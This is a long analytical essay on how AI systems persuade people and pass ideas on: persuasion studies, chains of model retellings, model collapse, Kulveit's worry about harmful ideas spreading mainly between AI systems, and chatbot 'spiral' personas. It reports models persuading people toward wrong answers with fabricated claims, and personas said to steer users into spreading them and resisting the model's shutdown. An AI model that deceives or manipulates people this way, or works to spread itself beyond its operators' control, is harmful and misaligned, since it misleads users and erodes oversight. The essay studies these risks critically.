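*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) tested persuasion in an online quiz that paid players for correct answers. A persuader, either a paid human or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each player towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Claude was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, so players who talked to it scored higher when it argued for right answers and lower when it argued for wrong ones. The prospect of losing money did not protect players from being misled, at least when they had no time to learn from their mistakes.

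### What expert humans cannot match

Human persuaders also make false claims, so judging persuasive AI fairly requires comparing it with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of people, all paid to argue for the same ten British policy positions. The models beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. The closest human group in this first round was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who trailed by 4.6 points even though they had chosen the issues themselves and researched them in advance.

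The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more checkable claims, and their effect rose by a point, which could be due to chance. The AI normally replied almost at once with messages averaging 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

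Producing a lot of material quickly therefore seems to account for most of the advantage. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims also helped persuade people. Participants were poor at spotting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that was false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's feeling that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

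Participants' failure to notice false claims is evidence against the idea that epistemic vigilance will filter out such claims in conversation. But the participants had little at stake, had no time to look anything up, and did not know whether their partner was human. Hugo Mercier argues that people are hard to fool with claims that could hurt them, and a policy discussion with a stranger rarely involves such claims. Not all models sacrificed accuracy. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

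### Why accuracy falls

Three explanations could account for the lost accuracy, and they call for different remedies. The model may make more mistakes because it makes more claims. Made-up claims may win audiences better than true ones, so tuning favors them. Or the model may have to defend a false position and run out of true claims to support it.

The first explanation fits the political experiments best. The methods that raised persuasion there, including the instruction to use facts and the reward model, usually raised the number of claims too. But a fixed error rate per claim cannot fully explain the results, because the share of accurate claims also fell. Suppose the March 2025 GPT-4o made 10 claims at 78% accuracy under the other instructions and 25 at 62% when told to use facts. The number of accurate claims would rise from 7.8 to 15.5, so only about half of the 15 extra claims would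 be accurate. The model may use its best-supported evidence first and then turn to weaker evidence.

A false claim might persuade better than a true one, or it might persuade equally well and so be worth adding once the true ones run out. The evidence is against the first possibility. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Among Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini made the highest share of false claims for the conspiracy theories and raised belief the least, while Claude made the lowest share and raised it the most. Ordinary GPT-4o, an older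 model, made an even lower share but raised belief less than any of the three. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that inventing claims is not what makes a model persuasive.

The weaker version has good support. In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people learned, or felt they learned, as much from the false ones. Tuning for persuasion would then favour making more claims, whether or not they are true. A developer who also penalises false claims should lose only the persuasion those claims added, which seems to be modest when the model has a good case to make.

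The experiments with conspiracy theories show what happens when a model argues for a false conclusion. Random assignment meant that the same model argued for and against the same kinds of theory, so the difference in accuracy must come from the side it argued. For ordinary GPT-4o, 22.8% of the claims made for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of those made against them. The truthfulness instruction also reduced persuasion far more on the false side than on the true side, presumably because true evidence for a false theory is scarce. So the second and third explanations work together here, since invention helps most when the conclusion is false. The third cannot explain the losses of accuracy in the political experiments, where the issues were balanced, or in El and Zou's news posts, where the model only had to summarise a genuine article.

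None of these experiments held the number of claims fixed while randomly replacing true claims with false ones, which would show how much making up claims helps to persuade people. The experiments also don't show why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a given person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. That would be the worst possibility for truth, because a list of false claims would then persuade people as well as an equally long list of true ones. Slowing the AI down does not distinguish these possibilities, because it changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims.

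### How much of the effect lasts

A campaign that tunes for retention needs people to stay persuaded, but most of the effect of a conversation fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people rated the policy positions again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

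The two follow-ups suggest that people do not drop a new opinion at a constant rate. If 60% of the remaining effect had vanished every month, about one ten-thousandth would have been left after ten months, but about one-seventh was. The two studies used different models and issues, and the later estimate is uncertain (between 0.4 and 3.3 points), but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain easily. Some opinions seem to fade within weeks, while others last much longer. The model of two competing ideas gives each idea a single drop rate d, so estimating d from a one-month follow-up would overstate the losses after the first few months.

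Persuasion's effects on actions may fade faster than its effects on opinions. The 2026 study also compared an AI with professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, when everyone received another £1, the researchers found no effect of either.

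These studies haven't measured how long people keep a false belief that an AI has given them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand could follow participants for two months because their experiment had made participants' beliefs more accurate. In the later experiments, the researchers had to correct everyone immediately for ethical reasons, so they couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The political studies don't answer the question either, because their issues were mostly about values and priorities. True and false beliefs might fade equally fast after a conversation. True beliefs might last longer because later experience and other sources keep confirming them, or false beliefs might last longer if they come with a ready answer to every objection.

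### From one conversation to a population

In all these experiments, each person talked to an AI or a paid persuader, and no participant tried to persuade another. The experiments therefore measure how well an AI persuades people, which is only one part of spread. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various kinds of human persuader. An idea that persuades half the people who hear it can still die out if those people rarely mention it to anyone.

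The researchers also paid people for their time, and conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long, and a short message is less persuasive. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Hackenburg and colleagues note that in online persuasion generally, messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how well they persuade each viewer. If the same is true of chatbots, the number of people a campaign can reach would matter more than the persuasive effects measured in these studies.

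Repetition could make up for the fading, or it could tire the audience. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. Because a quiz lasts minutes rather than the months of a political campaign, the result is only a reason not to estimate a campaign's effect by multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations.

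AI content for opposing sides of an argument may also cancel out, as Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models. If a conversation moves people by 12 points in either direction, and the effects add up, a population where 60% of conversations promote a false claim and 40% oppose it would move 2.4 points towards the claim on average. The balance would depend on who runs the models and which models agree to argue for falsehoods. In that case, GPT-5.2's refusals would matter more than any advantage truth has in the argument itself.

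Only the last experiment by Costello and colleagues measured anything close to spread. Before and after the conversation, people wrote an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After the case against the theory, the proportion who would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. After the case for the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was on the edge of statistical significance, and hardly at all with Gemini. Yet those models had changed people's private beliefs about equally in both directions.

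If people behave as they said they would, those an AI persuades to believe a conspiracy theory would mostly keep quiet about it, while those it persuades to reject the theory would speak up. True claims would then spread more easily than false ones, even though they are no more persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because a false post can damage their reputation. On Twitter, however, false stories reached more people than true ones. But a retweet takes a second and repeats someone else's words, while these participants had just spent several minutes on the subject and had to write the post themselves.

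## What changes when AI systems pass ideas on

In the persuasion experiments, people read text written by a model. Often, though, the next reader is another model. One program may condense a news report and a second may rewrite the summary for a newsletter, so a person sees only the last version. AI systems then pass ideas on alongside people, and what happens to an idea depends partly on how the systems retell it.

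### New variants, new carriers and new filters

Brinkmann and colleagues find their clearest case of new variation in the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, partly with a move that it had estimated a human player would have a one in ten thousand chance of making. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. By one measure, the quality of professional players' decisions barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the match. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves but also began to play moves that neither they nor AlphaGo had used before.

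An AI system helped better ideas spread in Go, where every game has a winner and a player who adopts a bad strategy soon finds out. There is no similarly quick test of a model's new explanation for why medicine has not cured cancer.

Language models also pass on what people have already written. Brinkmann and colleagues compare them to teachers and expect them to help preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost, including languages that few people still speak. But they do badly with communities that have produced little training text, so such a community could lose some of what makes its writing distinctive if it lets a model edit it. Because machines have different limits and biases from people, they may also preserve some ideas that people alone would have dropped.

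Machines and people each filter what the other produces. Recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, affect which ideas people see and who they see them from. For example, the "who to follow" suggestions on X gave the biggest boost to accounts that were already popular. People also choose among machines, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect cost, usefulness and harmfulness to influence the choice.

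### What a chain of models does to a text

Researchers can run transmission chains with language models in place of people. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, did this with the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They used material from five earlier experiments with people and registered their predictions in advance. ChatGPT shortened each text three times, each time working from its previous version, in five separate chains per experiment.

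In all five experiments, ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of detail that people had. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept more of the bad events, such as sitting near a man with a cold, than of the good ones, such as a move to business class. One character took an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it, and the summaries mostly described him as stealing it. The effect was largest for threats. ChatGPT was far more likely to keep a warning about sprained ankles from a report on an invented running shoe than a remark that the fabric may smell.

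Most of the change came in the first summary, so asking a model once to shorten a text is enough to produce it. Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the bias to the training text, which people had already filtered by retelling what interested them. But they used only one prompt, which allowed the model to leave things out, and they did not measure accuracy, so the details it kept may be as true as those it dropped.

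Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of fifty steps with six models that were common at the time. They started from twenty texts by people and told the models to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. To look for cultural attractors, they fitted a formula to the values at the start and end of the chains:

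final value = I + s × initial value

Each chain preserves a fraction s of the difference between two starting texts, so the starting text hardly matters when s is close to 0. Repeating the formula many times brings every text toward I/(1 − s), which is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I is 9 and s is 0.4 for reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling. Each chain then multiplies a text's difficulty by 0.4 and adds 9. A text that needs 20 years would need 17 after one chain and 15.8 after another, while a text that needs 5 would rise to 11 and then 13.4. With more chains, both would approach 15.

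Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost nothing. Attractors were stronger in less constrained tasks. Some also varied between models. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Results after a single step could be misleading. On one task, a Mistral model looked less toxic than a Llama model after the first step, but after nine steps the Llama model was much less toxic.

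Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and ran a hundred chains of a hundred steps for each starting text. Each copy of the model received a text with an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. At the end of each chain, one more copy rewrote the text for a human reader.

| What Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked | Original | After 100 retellings |
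|---|---|---|
| Details left from an invented news article | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the article in words | 195 | about 50 |
| Gap between the most and least assertive of ten texts (0–10 scale) | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoints left from a discussion of data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy discussions that mention trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Angry posts that still read as angry | 100% | 94% |
| Disgusted posts that still read as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

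The news article described a city's plan to renovate its libraries. About two-thirds of the details disappeared within twenty steps, and the rest were fairly stable. The city's name always survived. Hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one step, so a councilman's opinion that the budget was likely to grow would usually disappear or lose its "likely" almost immediately.

The ten texts about artificial sweeteners contained the same facts, but their tone ranged from tentative to "mathematical fact". All ten drifted to about 4.4 on the scale, a moderate level of confidence, so a reader of the final versions could no longer tell from the tone how sure the original writer had been. An angry, overconfident post about the hidden cancer cure might also sound measured after passing through such a chain.

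In chains of AI retellings, texts containing four arguments about a policy kept about 25% of the content of the arguments that people find persuasive and about 14% of the content of the weaker ones. Arguments for and against the policy survived about equally well. The advantage of strong arguments mostly disappeared when each argument had its own text, so it seems to depend on competition for space in a shrinking text. People pass on disgusting stories more readily than milder ones, but the AI retellings usually turned disgust into hope or anxiety. Anxious posts stayed almost intact through a hundred retellings, but the final rewrite for a human reader cut the share that still read as anxious from 96% to 27%, so some of the blandness comes from how the model writes for people.

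#### What readers made of the results

For each kind of text, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked about 200 people to read either the original or the final retold version. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while readers of the retold one answered 42% correctly. People rated the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals, by 0.6 points out of 7 for the cautious text and 0.9 for the assertive one. Readers of the retold cautious text were also one point more willing to share it, but no more inclined to use sweeteners.

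The loss of facts and the gain in credibility came from different texts. Readers rated the retold library article as less informative, so they noticed that something was missing. Readers also noticed when a text on a controversial campus speaker lost balance. Ratings of how fairly it presented both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5, while support for letting the speaker come hardly changed. It is plausible that people trusted the sweetener texts more while learning less from them, which would be more worrying, but the researchers did not test recall on those texts.

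The experiments used one model and one instruction, and asking for "the important parts" encourages a model to leave things out. Real texts also pass through different models. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly concerns chains of translations, adding languages or models often increased distortion.

#### When one model's output trains the next

Ideas can also pass between models when one is trained on text that another wrote. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, did this for ten generations with two small open models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

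Keeping the 70% of the text in each generation that did best on three tests sustained the score, while discarding a random 30% did not. The tests checked whether a reader could recover the content, whether the passage contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning. They concern language, and a consistent falsehood could pass all three. But the result suggests that checking each generation can preserve something that repeated copying would erode, and checking facts might do the same for accuracy.

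#### Catchy, bland or true

So far, chains of newer models seem to drift mostly towards bland text, though threats did well with the early ChatGPT and persuasive arguments did well with Gemini. None of these experiments measured whether the final text was true. The nearest evidence is a 2023 simulation by Chuang and colleagues, in which language models discussed topics with one another. Perez and colleagues cite it for finding that the models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information.

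Such a bias would help the true claim about cancer, since models are trained on many reliable sources that reject the hidden cure. It would help much less where the training text is wrong. Blandness could also harm a true claim. Chains often lose details like the number and the hedge in "Over 200 diseases, so a single cure is very unlikely". The claim may then become "cancer is complicated", which is true but gives people little reason to doubt a cover-up.

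### Ideas that ruin their carriers

In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that human culture has never kept ideas that destroy everyone who holds them. He worries that AI systems could remove this limit by carrying such ideas themselves.

Kulveit's main example is from southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British colonisers. A cattle disease was spreading at the time, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By his figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. The survivors had to ask the colonisers for help. Nobody seems to hold the belief today, and Kulveit concludes that it disappeared along with the community it destroyed.

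That conclusion is too strong. One reader replied that the Xhosa now number more than nine million, so the people outlived the belief. The survivors must have given it up, presumably because the ancestors did not come. The belief therefore declined both because some believers died and because others corrected a harmful error that was easy to see, and the case does not show which mattered more. A ruinous belief whose failure was harder to see might have lasted longer.

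The limit also takes effect only after the harm is done. Another reader mentioned Shakahola in Kenya, where hundreds of a preacher's followers starved to death in 2023. Even if no belief of this kind lasts, new ones can keep appearing. Kulveit himself points out that ideologies can last a long time if they direct harm at outsiders.

#### The comparison with disease

Kulveit compares this limit to a trade-off in epidemiology between how much a disease harms its host and how well it spreads. He says Ebola spreads poorly because it kills too many of its hosts too quickly, while COVID killed millions but left most hosts alive to pass it on.

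The model of two competing ideas can represent the trade-off between harm and spread. Let v be the chance per week that an idea removes its holder, by death or ruin, in addition to the chance d that the holder drops it. The idea with the higher b/(d + v) then wins. If harm did not help an idea spread, the mildest version would always win. A trade-off exists only if more harmful versions also spread faster, as when a larger amount of virus makes a patient both sicker and more infectious.

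Suppose that d is 0.2 and that b rises with harm as 1.5√v. The ratio is about 1.3 when v is 0.05, 1.7 when v is 0.2, and 1.3 again when v is 0.8, so a moderately harmful version does best. Timing also matters, because killing a host who is no longer infectious does little to reduce a disease's spread. Likewise, someone who recommends a useless cancer remedy for ten years before falling ill has already done most of the spreading.

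This limit protects only the hosts that a disease depends on. If a virus lives mainly in one species and sometimes infects another, its effect on the second species hardly matters to its survival. Kulveit argues that, in the same way, the effect on people would hardly matter to the survival of an idea that spreads mainly between AI systems. He thinks such ideas would be more likely to persuade people to pour resources into spreading them through AI than to encourage people to destroy themselves.

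He gives a harmless early example of such a loop. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article as a reason to use an eighth of a cup of glue. People had repeated the idea because it was absurd, but the systems repeated it as advice. AI systems could likewise cite an article refuting the hidden-cure rumour as support for it, especially if summaries omit the attribution.

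#### How far AI carriers weaken the limit

A calculation with invented numbers shows what follows from Kulveit's premises. Suppose each person who holds an idea wins over 0.3 other people a week and puts the idea into 0.1 AI systems a week, perhaps by adding it to a chatbot's saved instructions. People keep a harmless version for ten weeks, but a ruinous version removes its holder after two. Each AI carrier wins over one person in its lifetime and passes the idea to a other AI systems. If T is the number of weeks that a person holds the idea, the number of new carriers per carrier, λ, is the larger solution of:

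(λ − 0.3T)(λ − a) = 0.1T

The idea spreads if λ is above 1 and dies out if it is below.

| AI systems that each AI carrier passes the idea to (a) | λ, ruinous version | λ, harmless version |
|---|---|---|
| No AI carriers at all | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

Without AI carriers, the ruinous version dies out, as Kulveit says. With them, it can spread once a is above 0.5, even though its human holders could not sustain it alone. So the limit can disappear even when AI systems are not the only carriers.

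But the harmless version does better in every row. AI carriers weaken the selection against harm without creating any selection for it. One of Kulveit's readers objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa carriers, so by the same argument they should have evolved to destroy the Xhosa, and they have not. Another answered that ideas that don't depend on people should be indifferent to them rather than hostile.

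An idea can harm people even if its spread doesn't depend on them. People almost never pass on rabies or West Nile virus, so a human death barely affects the spread of either. Rabies is nearly always fatal once symptoms begin, while most people infected with West Nile virus never feel ill. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems might vary as widely in their effects on people who adopt them.

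Selection would favour harm if the harm helped the idea to spread, as in the case that worries Kulveit most. In the last row of the table, the ruinous version catches up with the harmless one if its holders put it into one AI system a week instead of one every ten weeks, perhaps by spending their savings on it. When a is 1.2, they would have to put it into more than three a week. The more AI systems pass an idea among themselves, the less often holders of the ruinous version have to put it into a system for it to keep up with the harmless one.

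#### Who controls the carriers

People still decide which AI systems run. If operators shut down or corrected enough of the systems that carry a ruinous idea, *a* in the table would fall below 0.5 and the idea would die out again. One of Kulveit's critics adds that police, property rights and elections would keep protecting people unless somebody overthrew the government, which is a different and more familiar danger.

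Kulveit replies that control doesn't help people whose preferences have changed. He writes that the Xhosa, given a vote, would have voted to kill the cattle. This is a fair reply for a belief that has already persuaded most people, but it assumes the difficult step, which is getting an idea to win over the operators or escape their attention so that they stop resisting it. Widespread trust in a bland, credible summary might make that step easier, but no experiment has tested this.

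It is also unclear how much of what people read would have to come from AI to change which beliefs spread. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulated a social network in which AI agents sent more messages than humans, adapted faster and had more influence over recommendations. The AI agents received 80% to 95% of the views. Agents designed for propaganda typically brought half of the simulated humans to an extreme belief, and up to 85% when agents believed only a few channels. Penalizing content that contradicted agents' beliefs made propaganda at most 8% less effective. The simulation shows what the AI's advantages could lead to, but it assumed those advantages, so it can't show whether real AI systems will have them. Its agents were also small neural networks rather than language models.

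When a reader asked Kulveit for concrete examples of how things would go wrong, he suggested that people might come to believe that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors and give them resources, or that it is wise to plug themselves into machines that produce constant pleasure. He also imagined ideologies that claim to have solved morality and demand sacrifices for fairly random causes. The critic from Belgium answered that people would probably use their resources badly in many ways, and saw no reason to single these out as a crisis. Each of Kulveit's scenarios requires somebody to persuade many people to act against their own interests. In the persuasion experiments, stated opinions shifted a lot, but most of the shifts faded within months, and the effect on later behavior was much weaker.

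### Chatbot personas that users helped to spread

One reader of Kulveit's essay thought the movement some call spiralism was already an example. It grew up around chatbot personas, characters that a model keeps up over many conversations, which often talked about spirals and awakening. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) after searching through many accounts, mostly on Reddit. Nearly all the cases involved GPT-4o, and they became common in the spring of 2025. Some users posted "seeds", texts that others could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar character.

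The posts and seeds are public. Lopez thinks the personas get their users to promote the personas' own interests, which include creating more personas, but this is her interpretation. She did not regard every case as harmful. Because she searched for her cases, they can't show how many GPT-4o users had such an experience or how many of those came to harm.

The personas might resemble one another because they spread, or because GPT-4o tended to produce the same character whenever a certain kind of user talked to it for long enough. In the second case, the spiral talk would be an attractor of the model that users reached separately. The seeds show that people tried to pass the personas on, but not that they often succeeded. Someone who pastes a seed has probably read about the personas and may already want one.

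*Persona Parasitology* (2026) extends the comparison with parasites to make testable predictions. It argues that the underlying pattern of text and ideas is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. On this view, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the pattern that produces it harms its users. This helps separate a chatbot's manner from its effects, but someone would still have to measure the effects.

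The personas are a poor test of Kulveit's argument about ideas that no longer need people, because users posted the seeds, opened the accounts and kept the conversations going. A persona that ruined its user would lose the person who posted for it, so the old limit still applied, although a seed can stay on a website long after its author has left. The personas are closer to Kulveit's other worry, about people who spend their own time and effort spreading an idea through AI. The reader who raised spiralism described its followers as willing carriers who helped AI systems communicate online and refused to let GPT-4o be shut down.

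An operator decides whether to keep a chatbot running, but users' attachment to it can affect that decision. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. Most of the protesters probably had nothing to do with spirals and simply liked the older model.

Nobody seems to have counted how many other people each user of a seed passes one to. If the average is below one, seeds alone could not have sustained the personas, which would mostly disappear when OpenAI withdrew or retrained GPT-4o, the model that produced them. If it is above one, the personas could outlast GPT-4o by moving to other models.

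## What makes a belief resistant to persuasion

A chatbot persona, a rumour or a cancer myth can survive with fewer new followers if it keeps the ones it has. In the model of two competing ideas, the drop rate d depends on how often believers meet a serious challenge and how likely each challenge is to change their minds. Someone who meets a challenge every six months, with a 10% chance of giving up the belief each time, has about a 19% chance of dropping it within a year.

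A belief is resistant to persuasion when holding it makes challenges less likely to reach the holder or to succeed, whereas many beliefs last only because nobody challenges them. *Epistemic health, epistemic immunity and epistemic inoculation* uses the term "epistemic immunity" for something similar, the robustness with which a person or community resists activities such as questioning certain ideas or believing certain sources. Under that definition, the protected ideas can be true or false.

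At least five mechanisms can make a belief resistant to persuasion: distrust of outsiders, a habit of reading counter-evidence as support, a feeling of clarity that ends inquiry, social penalties for doubt, and practice at refuting weak versions of opposing arguments.

### Distrust of outsiders

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community. In an epistemic bubble, members rarely hear other views, as when someone gets all their news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, members may hear other views often, but they have learned to distrust anyone who holds them. Members of an echo chamber must also share some core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders.

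Nguyen builds on Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's research on the American radio host Rush Limbaugh. Limbaugh attacked the mainstream media as a whole, and when he explained away an opposing view, he also questioned the honesty of the people who held it. Followers who believed him had a reason to dismiss the next critic before hearing the criticism.

Exposure to other views should burst a bubble, but Nguyen thinks it either has no effect on an echo chamber or strengthens it. Several social scientists have argued that worries about echo chambers are overblown because liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites. Nguyen replies that this is evidence only against bubbles, since people can read a newspaper every day without believing it.

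Distrust makes a belief hard to change because people take most evidence on trust. Someone who reads cancer survival figures trusts a charity, which relies on a registry, which relies on hospitals. If an online group for parents teaches its members that hospitals lie to protect their income from chemotherapy, better figures from hospitals won't persuade them.

### Counter-evidence that counts as support

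Some believers treat a denial of their belief as evidence for it. A technique that the philosopher Endre Begby calls "evidential preemption" can encourage this. For example, a group's leader might tell followers that doctors will deny the existence of a hidden cure. When doctors do deny it, the followers have heard what they expected, and they trust the leader more for having predicted it.

Something similar happened after a believer took a rifle to the Washington pizzeria, found no children and surrendered to police. According to Nguyen, members of the forum where the rumour had grown decided that he was a paid actor and that the conspiracy had staged the event.

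Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how these listeners differ from more trusting ones. The rule is simplest when written with odds. The new odds on a belief equal the old odds times the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false. As a hypothetical example, suppose three people each think there is a 60% chance that a cure is being hidden, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and an oncologist tells them no such cure exists.

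| What the listener expects | Chance of a denial if a cure is hidden | Chance of a denial if none is hidden | Belief after the denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists are mostly honest | 10% | 95% | 14% |
| Oncologists would deny it in any case | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Oncologists protest most when they have something to hide | 75% | 50% | 69% |

All three people follow the rule correctly and differ only in what they assume about oncologists. But if a denial raises the belief of the person in the last row to 69%, silence has to lower it, here to 43%. Someone who also treats silence as a sign of a cover-up is breaking the rule, because no belief can become more likely whatever is observed.

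*Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories* (Boudry, 2022) explains why conspiracy theories are easy to defend against contrary evidence. Plotters would try to hide the evidence and might plant false evidence, so a believer can expect both the lack of support and the evidence against the theory. Believers don't have to invent a strained excuse, because the excuse follows from the theory itself. *On epistemic black holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2024) uses the term "epistemic black holes" for belief systems that involve agents who deliberately avoid detection.

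Boudry thinks that this defence becomes less reasonable with time. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that events usually leave far more traces than anyone needs to reconstruct them. A burglar has to remove every footprint and fingerprint separately, and a plot with many members leaves far more to clean up. On the evening of 11 September 2001, the director of the CIA could already tell the president that al-Qaeda was behind the attacks. People who think the American government demolished the towers have never found comparable evidence, such as a document or confession, although the preparations would have taken weeks and involved dozens of people.

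Suspecting a plot can be reasonable early on, and some people who dismissed the first reports of Watergate were wrong. But if years of searching turn up nothing, believers must either accept that an honest investigation would have found something by now or conclude that the investigators are in on it. The second choice makes the supposed plot bigger, and a bigger plot should have left more traces. For example, if one company were hiding a cure, its competitors, who could make a fortune from it, would have to keep the secret too, as would universities and the health services of hostile countries.

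Philosophers who want to judge each conspiracy theory on its own merits reply that supporters can protect any theory by adding assumptions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, some astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846, astronomers found Neptune. Such rescues can be legitimate, but each added assumption makes the whole theory less probable. If the hidden-cure claim needs four more groups to keep the secret, and each has an independent one-in-four chance of doing so, the chance that all four do is 1 in 256. Believers who keep track of this drop in probability can still change their minds.

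### The feeling of having understood

People can also keep a belief because they stop thinking about it. In *The seductions of clarity*, Nguyen argues that nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so we need a signal that we have thought enough. We take confusion as a signal to continue and a feeling of clarity as a signal to stop. Anyone who can produce that feeling artificially can get people to stop before they notice a belief's flaws.

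People who understand something can sort cases quickly, see connections, come up with new explanations and pass their understanding on. Nguyen thinks a manipulator can imitate these abilities better than an honest teacher can, because the teacher has to be accurate. For example, the claim that a cure for cancer is being hidden gives the same explanation for a failed drug trial, the price of chemotherapy and the death of a friend, and anyone can repeat it in a sentence. An accurate account of the many kinds of cancer leaves most people with more questions than before.

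The feeling can arise without a conspiracy or any intent to deceive. Nguyen's other main example is the single score that bureaucracies use to sum up something complicated. The Human Development Index, for instance, ranks countries by quality of life. Administrators may adopt a score for good practical reasons, and people may then stop asking what it leaves out.

Nguyen has not tested this hypothesis directly, but he presents it as plausible and consistent with work from several fields. Two papers give it some support. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018), in *The Eureka Heuristic*, argue from experiments that people use flashes of insight to judge how good an idea is. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, argues that when something seems clear to a person, that experience can sometimes compel them to believe it.

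A feeling of clarity protects a belief mainly because people who have it stop looking for problems. It doesn't help them answer a problem that someone else raises, so in a conversation it should protect the belief less than distrust of the other speaker would.

### Penalties for doubt

Nguyen contrasts this kind of seduction with "epistemic intimidation", making people afraid of thinking otherwise, or uncomfortable doing so. A parent who questions the hidden cure in a support group built around it may lose the only friends who understand their situation. If members are afraid to question the cure, the group doesn't need a good answer.

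Social pressure changes what people say more easily than what they think. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to pick the line that matched another in length after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They agreed with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers down privately or when one of the actors gave the right answer.

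Silence can protect a belief by hiding doubters from one another. If 20 members of a group of 100 have doubts and all keep quiet, each of them sees 99 apparent believers. Asch's conformity experiments suggest that a single open dissenter could make a large difference, so a group that wants to keep its members has a reason to expel the first dissenter quickly.

However, even severe penalties for leaving a faith often fail to keep people in it. Jehovah's Witnesses generally shun baptised members who leave, but the Pew Research Center found in 2014 that only about a third of Americans raised as Jehovah's Witnesses still identified as Witnesses. Some of the rest probably left before baptism, when they had less to lose, so the figure doesn't measure how well the threat of shunning keeps baptised members from leaving.

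### Practice against weak arguments

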